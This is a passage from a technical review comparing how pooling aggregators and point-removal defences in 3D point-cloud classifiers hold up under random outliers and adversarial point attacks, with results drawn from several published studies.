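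The percentages in the two studies also mean different things. Mukhaimar and colleagues added outliers instead of replacing points, and reported their number as a percentage of the object's own points, so 50% means 1,024 outliers added to 2,048 real points, or a third of the resulting cloud. They also drew the outliers from a cube, whose corners may reach further out than the ball.

In their test on ModelNet40, histogram pooling reached about 70% accuracy at the 50% level, RANSAC about 60% and the truncated quadratic 40%. In Gould and colleagues' experiment, however, the truncated quadratic reached 83.2% when 30% of the points were outliers. The different outlier region and training settings may explain the gap, but it is still a reason not to treat any one of these figures as a property of the aggregator. The clean accuracies were 87% for the maximum and 84% for both the histogram and the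 truncated quadratic.

Real scans contain pieces of wall, floor or neighbouring furniture, which are a different kind of outlier because they form surfaces. Mukhaimar and colleagues trained on isolated ScanObjectNN objects with 1,024 points, then added background points at test time. For ModelNet40, they placed two artificial surfaces near each object. They did not optimise any of these positions against the network. Accuracies are in per cent.

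| Aggregator | Scans, clean | 200 added | 400 added | All background | CAD, clean | 200 added | 400 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 84 | 75 | 74 | 73 | 87 | 61 | 57 |
| Histogram | 80 | 79 | 77 | 70 | 83 | 78 | 66 |
| RANSAC | 75 | 73 | 70 | 63 | 81 | 78 | 66 |
| Truncated quadratic | 76 | 73 | 66 | 58 | 83 | 80 | 71 |

On CAD models, all three robust aggregators clearly beat max pooling once outliers are present. On real scans, only the histogram ever beats it, and with the full background max pooling is the most accurate of the four. Mukhaimar and colleagues judge robustness mainly by how far accuracy falls from its clean value, which favours an aggregator with low clean accuracy. For example, RANSAC lost only 2 percentage points on scans with 200 background points, but it was 2 percentage points less accurate than max pooling.

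The maximum loses most of its accuracy when the first 200 outliers are added and little with the next 200, presumably because more points on the same surfaces seldom set new maxima. The other three aggregators keep losing accuracy as more points are added to the surfaces.

Mode pooling was also robust to random noise on every point. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the truncated quadratic reached 76% accuracy, the histogram 70% and RANSAC 66%. When points were deleted at random instead, max pooling was the most accurate until 70% of them had been removed.

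Mukhaimar and colleagues also put histogram pooling at the end of DGCNN. Its clean accuracy was 84%, the same as PointNet's, but at the 50% outlier level it fell to 39%, compared with 69% for PointNet. Restricting neighbours to a fixed radius raised this to 51%, and a version with only two of the neighbourhood layers reached 70%. This fits the earlier argument that a robust final aggregator gives little protection when outliers have already altered the features of many real points.

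PointNet's alignment networks also reduce accuracy. With them, histogram pooling correctly classified 69% of clean clouds and 58% of clouds with outliers, compared with 84% and 69% without them.

### Random outliers on a transformer

*Robust Point Cloud Processing through Positional Embedding* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the newest comparison of aggregators under random outliers that a search found. Zheng, Li and colleagues tested several networks on ModelNet40, including PCT, a point-cloud transformer from 2021. They added between 2% and 100% extra points, drawn uniformly from a cube with coordinates from −1 to 1, and averaged the results over these levels.

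| Network | Clean | With random outliers |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 88.7 | 5.3 |
| PointNet++ | 92.5 | 50.9 |
| DGCNN | 91.9 | 33.5 |
| PCT | 91.9 | 28.5 |
| Fixed sines and cosines, mean pooling | 86.4 | 82.1 |

The network in the last row multiplies each point's coordinates by a fixed random matrix, takes the sines and cosines of the results and averages them over the cloud. Only the head is trained. Every feature lies between −1 and 1 regardless of the point's coordinates, so R is 2 and replacing k of n points moves each channel's mean by at most 2k/n. On clean clouds, the network's accuracy was 2.3 points lower than PointNet's and 5.5 points lower than PCT's. On rotated clouds, it scored 72.9% and PCT scored 83.6%.

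Mean pooling alone did not help PCT. The next table compares max and mean pooling. The "corrupted" results are averaged over five conditions that add outliers and three that apply noise to existing points, so they do not measure the effect of outliers alone.

| Features before pooling | Maximum, clean | Maximum, corrupted | Mean, clean | Mean, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCT | 91.9 | 48.1 | 91.2 | 47.3 |
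| PCT, untrained | 85.7 | 44.8 | 87.0 | 50.6 |
| Sines and cosines, trained attention | 89.9 | 52.3 | 88.8 | 62.3 |
| Sines and cosines, untrained attention | 82.7 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 76.7 |

The mean helps PCT somewhat when all the layers before pooling keep their random starting weights, and more when Zheng and colleagues replace its learned input features with sines and cosines. The gain is largest with both changes. Zheng and colleagues attribute the fragility of learned features to training on clean clouds, which does not prepare the network for unfamiliar positions. Attention also lets outliers alter the features of real points before aggregation. Gould and colleagues' success with the mean in PointNet does not carry over to a transformer when only the aggregator is changed.

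### One point at an optimised position

Tan and Kotthaus ran their 2021 one-point attack, which does not limit how far the point moves, on PointNet with four aggregators. The success rates are for clouds that the network classified correctly before the attack. The last column combines these rates with clean accuracy to estimate the share of all clouds that the network would still classify correctly after the attack. All figures are percentages.

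| Aggregator | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Still correct (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 87.1 | 98.7 | 1 |
| Mean | 83.8 | 44.8 | 46 |
| Sum | 76.7 | 16.7 | 64 |
| Median | 74.5 | 0.9 | 74 |

The median almost eliminates the attack's effect but lowers clean accuracy by 12.6 points. The size of that drop is uncertain because the clean accuracies for the maximum and the mean match the 2016 PointNet results to the decimal, so they may not come from the same training runs as the other two. In Sun and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, the median even had higher clean accuracy than the maximum or the sum, although it did much worse against shift attacks.

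Tan and Kotthaus suggest that a network is more stable when more points contribute to its prediction. Using integrated gradients, they found that on average 397 of 1,024 points supported the predicted class with the maximum, 719 with the mean and 868 with the sum. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every point contributes equally and close to 1 when a few contribute nearly everything, was 0.91 for the maximum, 0.53 for the mean and 0.49 for the sum.

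The median, with 548 supporting points and a Gini coefficient of 0.57, doesn't fit the pattern. Tan and Kotthaus explain its result separately by its insensitivity to extreme values. This second explanation is stronger, because replacing one point shifts each channel's median by at most one rank, and neighbouring values in a cloud of 1,024 points are usually close.

The comparison between the sum and the mean is harder to interpret. For clouds of 1,024 points, the sum is 1,024 times the mean, and the head's weights can compensate for that factor, so the two designs can represent the same classifiers. Yet the attack succeeded almost three times as often against the mean. The difference must come from how the networks trained or how well the optimiser worked on them, so a gap of nearly 30 percentage points in this experiment need not reflect the aggregator's robustness.

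In the attacks on the mean, the moved point ended up an average of 2.96 from the nearest original point. Two points in a ball of radius 1 are at most 2 apart, so at least some of the moved points had left the ball. Limiting the coordinates would probably lower the success rate considerably, as expected from the bounded-feature argument.

The 0.9% for the median comes from a gradient attack, and a point has no gradient in any channel where it does not supply the middle value. The attack may therefore have failed partly because of its optimiser. One point has only three coordinates, so a search over a fine grid of positions would test this without gradients. Tan and Kotthaus did not report such a search, or results for the median when the attacker optimises 10 or 100 points. Gould and colleagues and Mukhaimar and colleagues used no optimised outliers, so their accuracies for Huber, Welsch,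 truncated quadratic and mode pooling are little evidence of how these methods would perform against an attacker who places points just inside a cut-off.

### Trimmed means

Two searches found no test of an ordinary trimmed mean in a point-cloud classifier, with either random or optimised outliers. The truncated quadratic comes closest but, unlike a trimmed mean, it does not drop a fixed share of values.

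The closest test of a fixed trimming share comes from graph networks, which are a different kind of model. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies citation networks, in which each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. The classifier predicts a paper's subject by repeatedly averaging the features of the paper and its neighbours. An attacker adds or deletes citations.

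The first test covered every possible change to a single edge of each paper in two of the datasets, Cora and Citeseer. Adding one edge could change the ordinary network's prediction for 80% of papers in Cora and 85% in Citeseer, while deleting one could do so for only 14% in each. In point clouds, inserted points are likewise much more harmful than deleted ones.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the weighted mean with a median or with a trimmed mean that drops 45% of the values at each end. They attacked 1,000 papers with Nettack, an algorithm that searches for damaging edges, and allowed it one to five changes per paper. Their robustness score multiplies the accuracy at each number of changes by that number and adds the results, so a perfect classifier would score 15. The figures under "attacked" are this score divided by 15, which gives a weighted average accuracy in per cent. They are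 for attacks on edges that touch the target paper.

| Dataset | Mean, clean | Trimmed, clean | Median, clean | Mean, attacked | Trimmed, attacked | Median, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 14 | 30 | 31 |
| Cora-ML | 86.0 | 85.7 | 86.1 | 20 | 37 | 38 |
| Citeseer | 71.2 | 71.7 | 72.4 | 13 | 24 | 24 |
| Pubmed | 85.7 | 85.2 | 86.0 | 8 | 25 | 25 |

Both robust aggregators roughly double or triple accuracy under attack with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data, though most predictions under attack are still wrong. The loss on clean data may be larger for point clouds. Papers tend to cite others on the same subject, so a typical neighbour in a citation graph is informative, but a mug's handle may occupy only a small share of the points, and a robust aggregator could discard it as an outlier.

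The trimmed mean in this experiment is also nearly the same as the median. Dropping 45% of the values at each end, rounded down, leaves only the middle one or two when there are ten or fewer, and their mean is the median. The papers in these four datasets combine four to seven values on average, including their own. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a lighter trim, such as 10% at each end of 1,024 values, would perform.

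Nettack chooses edges using a simplified network that averages each node's neighbours. The attack is optimised against that network but not adapted to a median or a trimmed mean, so a search designed for those aggregators could well reduce accuracy under attack further.

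## Why median pooling does badly when every point is shifted

Moving a single point almost never changed the prediction of Tan and Kotthaus's median-pooling network. But when Sun and colleagues compared three aggregators in 2020 under attacks that could move every point slightly, the median did worse than both the maximum and the sum. Breakdown points can't explain this, because they measure how many corrupted values an aggregator can tolerate, and a shift attack changes every value.

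### How far a small shift moves each aggregator

Suppose every value in a channel moves by at most δ. The mean then moves by at most δ, and so does the j-th smallest value, xⱼ, for every j. At least j of the clean values are no larger than xⱼ. After the shift, those values are no larger than xⱼ + δ, so the new j-th smallest value is too. The same argument in reverse gives a lower limit of xⱼ − δ. The maximum, the median and the trimmed mean are each a sorted value or an average of sorted values, so they also move by at most δ. An attacker who raises every value by δ moves all four aggregators by exactly δ, so this limit can't be used to rank them.

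The truncated quadratic has no such limit. Suppose α = 0.4, with five values at 0 and the other five at 0.99, 1, 1, 1 and 1.01. The pooled value is 0, because the group at 0 is slightly tighter. If the attacker moves two of the zeros to −0.02 and 0.02, and moves 0.99 and 1.01 to 1, the group at 1 becomes tighter. The pooled value then jumps to 1, although no value has moved by more than 0.02.

A limit on the combined movement does separate the mean from the maximum and median. Let eᵢ be the movement of value i, and require √(e₁² + … + eₙ²) ≤ δ. The mean can move by at most δ/√n, which happens when every value moves by that amount. The maximum can rise by the full δ if the attacker moves only the largest value. The median can also move by δ, but only if there is a wide enough gap next to the middle value. In a crowded channel, the attacker must also lift the values just above the middle. For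 1,001 values evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and δ = 0.1, the maximum can rise by 0.1, the median by about 0.031 and the mean by 0.0032.

These limits apply to feature values, but the attacker moves coordinates. If a feature changes by at most L per unit of distance, a budget of 0.05 per coordinate can change each of its values by at most about 0.087 · L. Training determines L, and the head determines how much a change in the pooled vector affects the prediction. Two networks whose aggregators have the same limit can therefore differ a lot in robustness.

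The smallest L that works for all inputs is called the Lipschitz constant. Nikolentzos and Skianis (2025), in *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*, computed these constants for three aggregators and three measures of distance between two sets of vectors. For sets of equal size, the matching distance is the smallest total distance over all ways of pairing the vectors in one set with those in the other, and the earth mover's distance is that total divided by the number of pairs. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any vector in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other. The table gives the constants for sets of n vectors with d channels.

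| Distance | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth mover's | n | 1 | n |
| Matching | 1 | 1/n | 1 |
| Hausdorff | none | none | √d |

Nikolentzos and Skianis did not analyse the median, but the sorted-order argument above shows that its constants in the first two rows are at most n and 1, as for the maximum. The median has no such constant for the Hausdorff distance. For example, a channel with 501 zeros and 500 ones has median 0, and a channel with 500 zeros and 501 ones has median 1, but the Hausdorff distance between them is zero.

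When features have more than one channel, the mean also has a smaller worst-case bound than the maximum or the median. If each feature vector has d channels and moves by at most δ in straight-line distance, the mean vector moves by at most δ. The vector of maxima can move by √d · δ, because a different point may supply the maximum in each channel and move by the full δ in that channel. The coordinate-wise median has the same limit. The maximum may stay far below this limit in practice, since Nikolentzos and Skianis found on ModelNet40 that the bounds for the maximum were loose, while those for the mean were tight.

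They also tested small networks on randomly changed inputs. Adding one point to each ModelNet40 cloud, chosen for its large distance from the origin, lowered accuracy by 20.1 percentage points with max pooling and 2.0 with mean pooling. On film reviews represented as sets of word vectors, adding random noise to every vector lowered accuracy by 13.6 points with mean pooling and 4.8 with max pooling. The film review test is weak evidence about shift attacks in general. Its results varied widely between runs, and the noise was always between 0 and 0.2, so it pushed every vector in the same direction and averaging could not cancel it.

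### Adversarial training with three aggregators

Sun and colleagues compared the aggregators in networks that had learned to resist shifts. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that minimise

average over training clouds P of max over allowed shifts s of loss(θ, P + s).

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so each round of training approximates it:

1. Take a batch of training clouds.
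2. Run a short PGD attack on them, using the current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked clouds, with the original labels.

The network therefore learns to resist only the shifts that step 2 finds.

Sun and colleagues used seven PGD steps in training and 200 in testing. Each attack started from a random shift and could move each coordinate by up to 0.05. They trained PointNet without its alignment networks, along with DeepSets and DSS, two networks that also feed each channel's maximum back into every point's features before the final pooling. Within each network, they varied only the final aggregator. The table gives clean and robust accuracy on ModelNet40 in per cent.

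| Aggregator | PointNet, clean | PointNet, robust | DeepSets, clean | DeepSets, robust | DSS, clean | DSS, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 80.5 | 16.1 | 71.1 | 21.8 | 78.8 | 21.5 |
| Sum | 76.3 | 25.1 | 54.1 | 24.8 | 73.3 | 25.3 |
| Median | 84.6 | 7.5 | 72.7 | 11.0 | 82.4 | 9.3 |

Median pooling has the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy in all three networks. With PointNet, it labels about 185 of the 2,468 test objects correctly under attack, compared with about 620 for sum pooling.

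In a smaller test on ScanObjectNN, with only one attack step in training, robust accuracy followed the same order: 18.3% for the sum, 16.8% for the maximum and 8.2% for the median. The median's clean accuracy was 68.4%, below the maximum's 75.2%, so its advantage on clean CAD models does not extend to real scans.

### How the median slows the attack

Sun and colleagues attribute median pooling's poor result to the way attacks are generated during adversarial training. They ran PGD on ordinarily trained networks, recorded the loss after each step, and found that it took many more steps to rise with median pooling. The seven steps used in training would therefore produce only mild attacks. The network would train on nearly harmless clouds, which fits its high clean accuracy, and then face much stronger attacks during testing.

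An example with 1,001 values, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, shows how large this effect could be. The attacker wants to raise the pooled value and can raise each value by at most 0.05. One training step raises a value by 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

With the mean, every value has a gradient, so they all rise together and the mean gains 0.05 in seven steps. The maximum also gains 0.05, because the same point stays the largest. With the median, only the middle value has a gradient. One step lifts it past several neighbours, and the next value up, 0.001 higher, becomes the median. Seven steps therefore raise the median by only 0.007, about a seventh of the possible 0.05.

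The test uses 200 steps of size 0.005, which raise the median by 0.042. Reaching 0.05 takes 275 steps. The numbers would differ in a real network, where each point supplies values to many channels and moving it to attack one channel may help or hinder the attack on another. But the calculation is also consistent with the results for Sun and colleagues' median network, whose robust accuracy was still falling after 1,000 steps, while most of the others had settled by 200. Its robust accuracy of 7.5% is therefore probably well above its accuracy against the worst shift.

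Their other attacks test the explanation further. FGSM takes one step of the full 0.05. BIM takes 200 steps of 0.00025 from the original cloud, so a coordinate reaches the 0.05 limit only if it moves the same way every time. MIM uses the same steps but adds each new gradient to a running total and follows the sign of that total. SPSA and the evolution attack use only the network's outputs and can query it up to 2,000 times per cloud. The table shows PointNet's accuracy in per cent after adversarial training.

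| Aggregator | FGSM | BIM | MIM | SPSA | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 72.8 | 24.3 | 23.5 | 69.2 | 53.4 |
| Sum | 44.4 | 33.5 | 37.5 | 65.3 | 52.7 |
| Median | 77.6 | 23.3 | 14.5 | 71.1 | 57.8 |

Median pooling is the most accurate of the three methods against a single-step attack but the least accurate against MIM, which takes several steps. Its accuracy falls by 63 points between the two attacks, while sum pooling's falls by only 7. A defence whose accuracy depends this much on the number of steps mostly works by hiding the direction in which the attacker should move the points.

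The difference between BIM and MIM also supports this explanation. MIM's running total of gradients lowers accuracy with median pooling by another 9 percentage points, barely affects the maximum and makes the attack on the sum less effective. Under BIM, a point stops moving once it no longer supplies a middle value, but under MIM it keeps moving because its earlier gradients remain in the total.

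The attacks that don't use gradients are less informative. Sun and colleagues note that these attacks are weaker than white-box ones against their own pooling method, and take this as a sign that the method does not merely obscure gradients. Median pooling passes the same check, with 57.8% accuracy under the evolution attack and 14.5% under MIM, even though its gradients are clearly a poor guide for an attacker. A search limited to 2,000 queries for 3,072 coordinates may be too weak to expose the problem.

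For the maximum, they blame step 3 of training. Each channel passes its gradient to one point, so the other 1,023 points don't help train the feature map for that channel. This is plausible, and the maximum's drop of 49 points between FGSM and MIM suggests that one-point gradients hamper the attack as well. But the median also passes its gradient to only one or two points per channel, so it has both problems. The sum has neither problem. Sun and colleagues attribute its low clean accuracy to giving every point equal weight, which blurs the differences between objects.

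The experiment would be more conclusive if it included a median network trained with several hundred attack steps, or with momentum. If the explanation is right, such training should narrow the gap considerably. Until someone tries this, the ranking measures how well short PGD attacks train each network, and may be a poor guide to how robust a median network could be.

### Learned weights for sorted values

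Sun and colleagues then looked for an aggregator that passes gradients to many points without treating them all alike. They first tried three forms of attention. In the simplest, the network scores each point and averages the feature vectors, giving more weight to points with higher scores. Each point gets one weight for all its channels. This method hardly improved on the sum.

Sorting each channel separately worked better. Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2019), in *FSPool*, had introduced this idea for set data in general, with no thought of attacks. For channel j, sort the n values from largest to smallest, s₁ⱼ ≥ … ≥ sₙⱼ, and compute

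gⱼ = w₁ⱼ · s₁ⱼ + … + wₙⱼ · sₙⱼ.

Training sets the weights, and each weight belongs to a rank rather than a particular point, so the order of the input doesn't matter. With 1,024 points and 1,024 channels, this adds about a million weights, which more than doubles the size of PointNet without alignment networks.

FSPool handles sets of varying size by storing about 20 numbers per channel, interpolating linearly between them, and taking each rank's weight from the resulting curve.

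Wang, Tan and colleagues (2020) introduced SoftPool in *SoftPoolNet* to reconstruct missing parts of objects. It sorts whole feature vectors by one channel at a time and keeps the top 32 vectors from each sorting. A small convolutional layer then combines the kept vectors. The number of channels has to be small, so Sun and colleagues used eight.

DeepSym is Sun and colleagues' own design. It first applies another linear map to each feature vector, because ReLU layers set many features to exactly zero and sorting can't separate ties. It then sorts each channel and passes the sorted list through a small network:

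gⱼ = MLP(s₁ⱼ, …, sₙⱼ).

All channels share the MLP, which has five layers of size 512, 128, 32, 8 and 1. On PointNet, classifying one object took 3.10 milliseconds with DeepSym and 2.21 with max pooling.

The next table gives percentage accuracy, using the same training and test as for the fixed aggregators. PMA is a form of attention with several sets of scores.

| Pooling | PointNet, clean | PointNet, robust | DeepSets, robust | DSS, robust |
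|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 73.5 | 22.1 | 23.2 | 23.9 |
| Gated attention | 75.1 | 23.2 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| PMA | 73.9 | 25.4 | 20.9 | 23.9 |
| FSPool | 82.8 | 29.8 | 25.3 | 26.1 |
| SoftPool | 79.8 | 30.1 | 24.9 | 26.5 |
| DeepSym | 82.7 | 33.6 | 26.9 | 31.4 |

On PointNet, DeepSym has twice the robust accuracy of max pooling and higher clean accuracy. Its robust-accuracy gain over sum pooling is much less certain on other networks. On DeepSets, the gain is 2.1 points, or about 50 test objects, although DeepSym's clean accuracy is 20 points higher.

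DeepSym's accuracy also fell only 6 percentage points, from 61.4% under FGSM to 55.4% under MIM, so its robustness, unlike the median's, doesn't depend on the attack being weak.

With 20 attack steps in training and the other settings unchanged, DeepSym reached 47.0% robust accuracy on PointNet, compared with about 40.5% for SoftPool and 18.5% for max pooling. In a separate experiment with seven steps, Sun and colleagues made the task easier by not randomly rotating the training objects. The baselines became more robust, but DeepSym still had the highest robust accuracy.

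### The median and the trimmed mean as fixed weights

Most of the simple aggregators are special cases of FSPool. In this table, t is the number of values the trimmed mean drops at each end, and n is odd for the median.

| Aggregator | Weights | Sum of absolute weights | Root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 for the first rank, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 for the middle rank, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1 |
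| Mean | 1/n for every rank | 1 | 1/√n |
| Trimmed mean | 1/(n − 2t) for the kept ranks, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1/√(n − 2t) |
| Sum | 1 for every rank | n | √n |

The last two columns give the pooled value's sensitivity to shifts. If every value moves by at most δ, the value at each rank also moves by at most δ, so the pooled value moves by at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights. If instead the Euclidean norm of the movements is at most δ, the pooled value moves by at most δ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, because sorting never increases the Euclidean distance between two lists.

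FSPool with 20 stored numbers can only approximate a median because its weights have to rise and fall gradually. The narrowest peak centred on the middle rank covers about 16% of the ranks.

SoftPool can't represent a median of 1,024 values, because it keeps only the 32 highest. In any one channel, 32 inserted points with high enough values would therefore displace all the real points.

FSPool loses the guarantee against outliers because training can set its weights to any values. A weighted sum of sorted values stays bounded under k arbitrary replacements only if the weights of the k highest and k lowest ranks are exactly zero. If the first rank has a weight of 0.001, an outlier of size M contributes 0.001 · M, which has no limit. Learned weights will rarely be exactly zero, so FSPool's breakdown point is normally 1/n, the same as for the maximum. Training on shift attacks does not penalise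 sensitivity to distant outliers, because these attacks never contain one.

If all the feature values lie within a range of width R, replacing k of them changes the pooled value by at most kR times the largest absolute weight. For the mean, this limit is kR/n, as before. Capping the absolute weights at 2/n would therefore keep the change in FSPool's output within twice the mean's limit, and fixing the weights of the highest and lowest ranks at zero would restore a positive breakdown point. Sun and colleagues made neither change and did not test DeepSym against inserted points, so its figures of 33.6% and 47.0% are evidence only about shifted points.

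In theory, an ordinary trimmed mean looks like a good compromise. Dropping 102 of 1,024 values at each end protects it against distant outliers, and its factor under a combined limit is 0.035, close to the mean's 0.031. It passes gradients to 820 points per channel, so it should avoid the problem that slows attacks on the median. Searches on this topic found no adversarially trained point-cloud network that uses a trimmed mean.

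### Later results

The absolute figures for max pooling soon looked too low. In *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions* (2021), Sun, Cao and colleagues trained PointNet on ModelNet40 with the same budget of 0.05 and the same number of PGD steps, seven in training and 200 in testing. They did not vary the pooling. Robust accuracy was 33.6% with PointNet's usual training recipe, the same as DeepSym's result on PointNet from the year before. It rose to 37.9% after they removed the alignment networks and lowered the learning rate in stages.

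Differences in training steps and data augmentation may account for much of the increase from 16.1%. Changing the training recipe moved the result by more than the gap between max pooling and DeepSym, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The ranking may still be right, because a better recipe might help DeepSym too.

The rest of the network matters at least as much as the aggregator. With the tuned recipe, DGCNN reached 62.0% and the transformer PCT 49.1%. The 2020 comparison left out networks like DGCNN because their nearest-neighbour search was expected to make adversarial training ineffective. Given DGCNN's result, this worry was largely unfounded. Sun, Cao and colleagues suggest that DGCNN's local features keep the effect of a shifted point from spreading, while attention lets each point affect all the others. Adversarially pretraining PointNet to reassemble shuffled pieces of objects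 raised its robust accuracy to 52.1%, again without a new aggregator.

Proofs of robustness to shifts can't easily settle the ranking of pooling methods either. A verifier tracks upper and lower bounds on every feature through the network. Mean pooling is linear, so it passes the bounds on without further approximation, but the maximum has to be approximated. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) found that existing verifiers lost a lot of precision at max-pooling layers with thousands of inputs. A tighter approximation increased the number of proofs by up to 15.6%. *3DVerifier* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) also treats average pooling as linear and uses a special approximation for the maximum. If mean pooling gets a larger proven radius than max pooling, the reason may be the looser bound on the maximum rather than a difference in robustness.

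The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) repeats the 2020 conclusion that sorting-based pooling improves adversarial training, but adds no new measurements of it. Searches found no study from 2025 or 2026 that reruns or disputes the comparison. Recent work changes the training rather than the pooling. To resist sensor faults, *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* (2025) deletes the points that contribute most to the prediction, distorts the rest and trains on the result. Alonso and colleagues add a term to the training loss that ties a network's features more closely to the geometry of the object's surface. Over five networks and a range of attacks, this raised robust accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points on ModelNet40 and 9 on ScanObjectNN, without adversarial training.

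## Removing suspicious points before classification

A robust aggregator acts on feature values, after the network has processed the outliers. A defence can instead drop suspicious points before the network computes any features. The dropped points then can't alter their neighbours' features, as they would in DGCNN if they were kept.

### Statistical outlier removal

The standard filter is statistical outlier removal, which drops points that lie far from their neighbours:

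1. For each point i, compute dᵢ, the mean distance to its k nearest neighbours.
2. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of all these distances.
3. Keep the point only if dᵢ < μ + α·σ.

Defences commonly use k = 2 and α = 1.1. Like a trimmed mean, the filter discards extreme data, but it uses positions instead of features, trims only the high end and does not drop a fixed number of points. If the distances dᵢ are normally distributed, it drops about 14% of the points in a clean cloud.

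Both μ and σ have a breakdown point of 1/n, so one distant point can raise the threshold as far as the attacker likes. For example, suppose the distances dᵢ of 1,000 real points follow a bell curve with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.01. The attacker adds ten outliers with dᵢ = 0.3, and then a decoy with dᵢ = 20.

| Added points | μ | σ | Threshold | Median-based threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
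| None | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| Ten outliers | 0.052 | 0.027 | 0.082 | 0.061 |
| Ten outliers and the decoy | 0.072 | 0.628 | 0.763 | 0.061 |

The filter removes all ten outliers when there is no decoy, but if the decoy is added, it removes only that point. Running the filter a second time would remove the ten outliers, as would rejecting points outside the sphere that contains the object.

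The last column replaces μ with the median of the distances and σ with 1.48 times their median absolute deviation, which is the median absolute difference between the distances and their median. The factor of 1.48 makes the result match σ when the distances follow a bell curve. To move this threshold arbitrarily far, an attacker would have to add about as many points as the cloud already has. The threshold would still remove about 14% of the clean points.

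A median-based threshold does not remove tight clusters. With k = 2, three inserted points that lie 0.01 apart each have dᵢ = 0.01, so they pass the filter wherever they are. Setting a minimum dᵢ as well would catch them, but not three points 0.05 apart, which is the typical spacing on the object. A larger k forces the attacker to use at least k + 1 points per cluster, but it also makes thin parts of real objects look isolated. The clusters of 32 points that Xiang and colleagues added to objects are large enough to pass the filter in this way.

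### DUP-Net and the attack that includes the filter

DUP-Net, a defence from 2019, applies statistical outlier removal and then PU-Net, an upsampling network that fills in the surface with new points. The filter is meant to remove the attacker's changes, and the upsampler is meant to restore the object's shape. Sun and colleagues tested DUP-Net in 2020 on ModelNet40, with PointNet as the classifier. They used an optimisation attack that penalises the L2 size of the change and aimed it at successively larger parts of the defence. The middle columns show accuracy in per cent.

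| Attack optimised against | PointNet | With upsampling only | Full DUP-Net | Mean L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.3 | 87.5 | 86.3 | 0 |
| PointNet | 0.0 | 23.9 | 84.5 | 0.77 |
| PointNet with upsampling | 2.3 | 0.0 | 74.7 | 0.71 |
| Full DUP-Net | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.62 |

DUP-Net keeps 84.5% accuracy when the attacker ignores it and 0.0% when the attacker takes it into account.

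Gradients can still reach the points that the filter keeps, because it leaves their coordinates unchanged and the upsampler and the classifier are both differentiable. The decision to keep or drop a point is a step, so it gives no useful gradient, but a small movement usually leaves it unchanged. The attack can therefore treat the current selection as fixed, compute gradients for the surviving points, move them and run the filter again.

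The defence roughly doubled the average change the attacker had to make. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, the change would be about 0.05 per point instead of 0.024. Sun and colleagues considered the altered clouds almost indistinguishable from the originals by eye.

Attacks that shift every point slightly leave the filter even less to remove. DUP-Net's accuracy fell to 5.4% under 200 steps of PGD with a limit of 0.01 per coordinate. No point can move more than about 0.017 under that limit, so few points become isolated. Sun and colleagues also found that the upsampler is sensitive to such shifts.

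### Masking local features in GvG-PointNet++

GvG-PointNet++, from 2020, filters inside the network. PointNet++ computes a feature vector for each neighbourhood, and GvG-PointNet++ uses it to predict a gather vector, which points from the neighbourhood's centre to the centre of the whole object. If the gather vector ends more than 0.08 from the true centre, the network sets that neighbourhood's features to zero. Training combines the usual classification loss with a second loss that measures how far the gather vectors end from the true centre.

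The original evaluation used PGD on the classification loss alone, and the masking hindered its gradients. Sun and colleagues tried two attacks that account for the mask. One increases the classification loss while keeping the arrows accurate, so that the network keeps using the altered features. The other ignores the classification loss and makes the arrows inaccurate, so that the network discards most of its features and has too few left to classify the object. Accuracies are in per cent.

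| PGD objective | Limit 0.01 per coordinate | Limit 0.05 per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 30.6 | 5.4 |
| Both losses | 20.1 | 2.2 |
| Arrows only | 17.9 | 0.0 |

Any learned filter creates a risk that an attacker will trigger it to delete genuine data, and the arrows-only attack exploits this. But masking was a weak defence even against the original objective, with only 5.4% accuracy at the usual limit of 0.05.

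### Attention pooling in CAP

In 2023, Ding, Jiang and colleagues, in *CAP*, replaced max pooling with attention and changed the training as well. Their pooling layer learns one query vector ω_c for each class c. For a point with feature vector hᵢ, the weight for class c and the pooled vector for that class are

αᵢ,c = exp(hᵢ·ω_c / τ) / [exp(hᵢ·ω₁ / τ) + … + exp(hᵢ·ω_C / τ)],

ĥ_c = α₁,c·h₁ + … + αₙ,c·hₙ.

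The temperature τ keeps the attention from concentrating on a few points, and a final layer merges the C class vectors into one. During training, an extra loss pulls together the pooled vectors of objects in the same class and pushes apart those of different classes. This loss starts as an average over all pairs in a batch and gradually shifts to the hardest pairs.

This pooling has a breakdown point of 1/n, the same as a sum, so it is not robust in that sense. Each point's weights add up to 1 over the classes, so the class vectors add up to the sum of all the feature vectors. Making a single feature vector arbitrarily large therefore moves at least one class vector arbitrarily far.

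In its own tests, CAP nevertheless cut the average success rate of nine attacks against PointNet on ModelNet40 from 70.2% to 2.7%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 86.2% to 86.8%. The attacks included PGD, GeoA3, and the methods of Xiang and colleagues for adding and shifting points.

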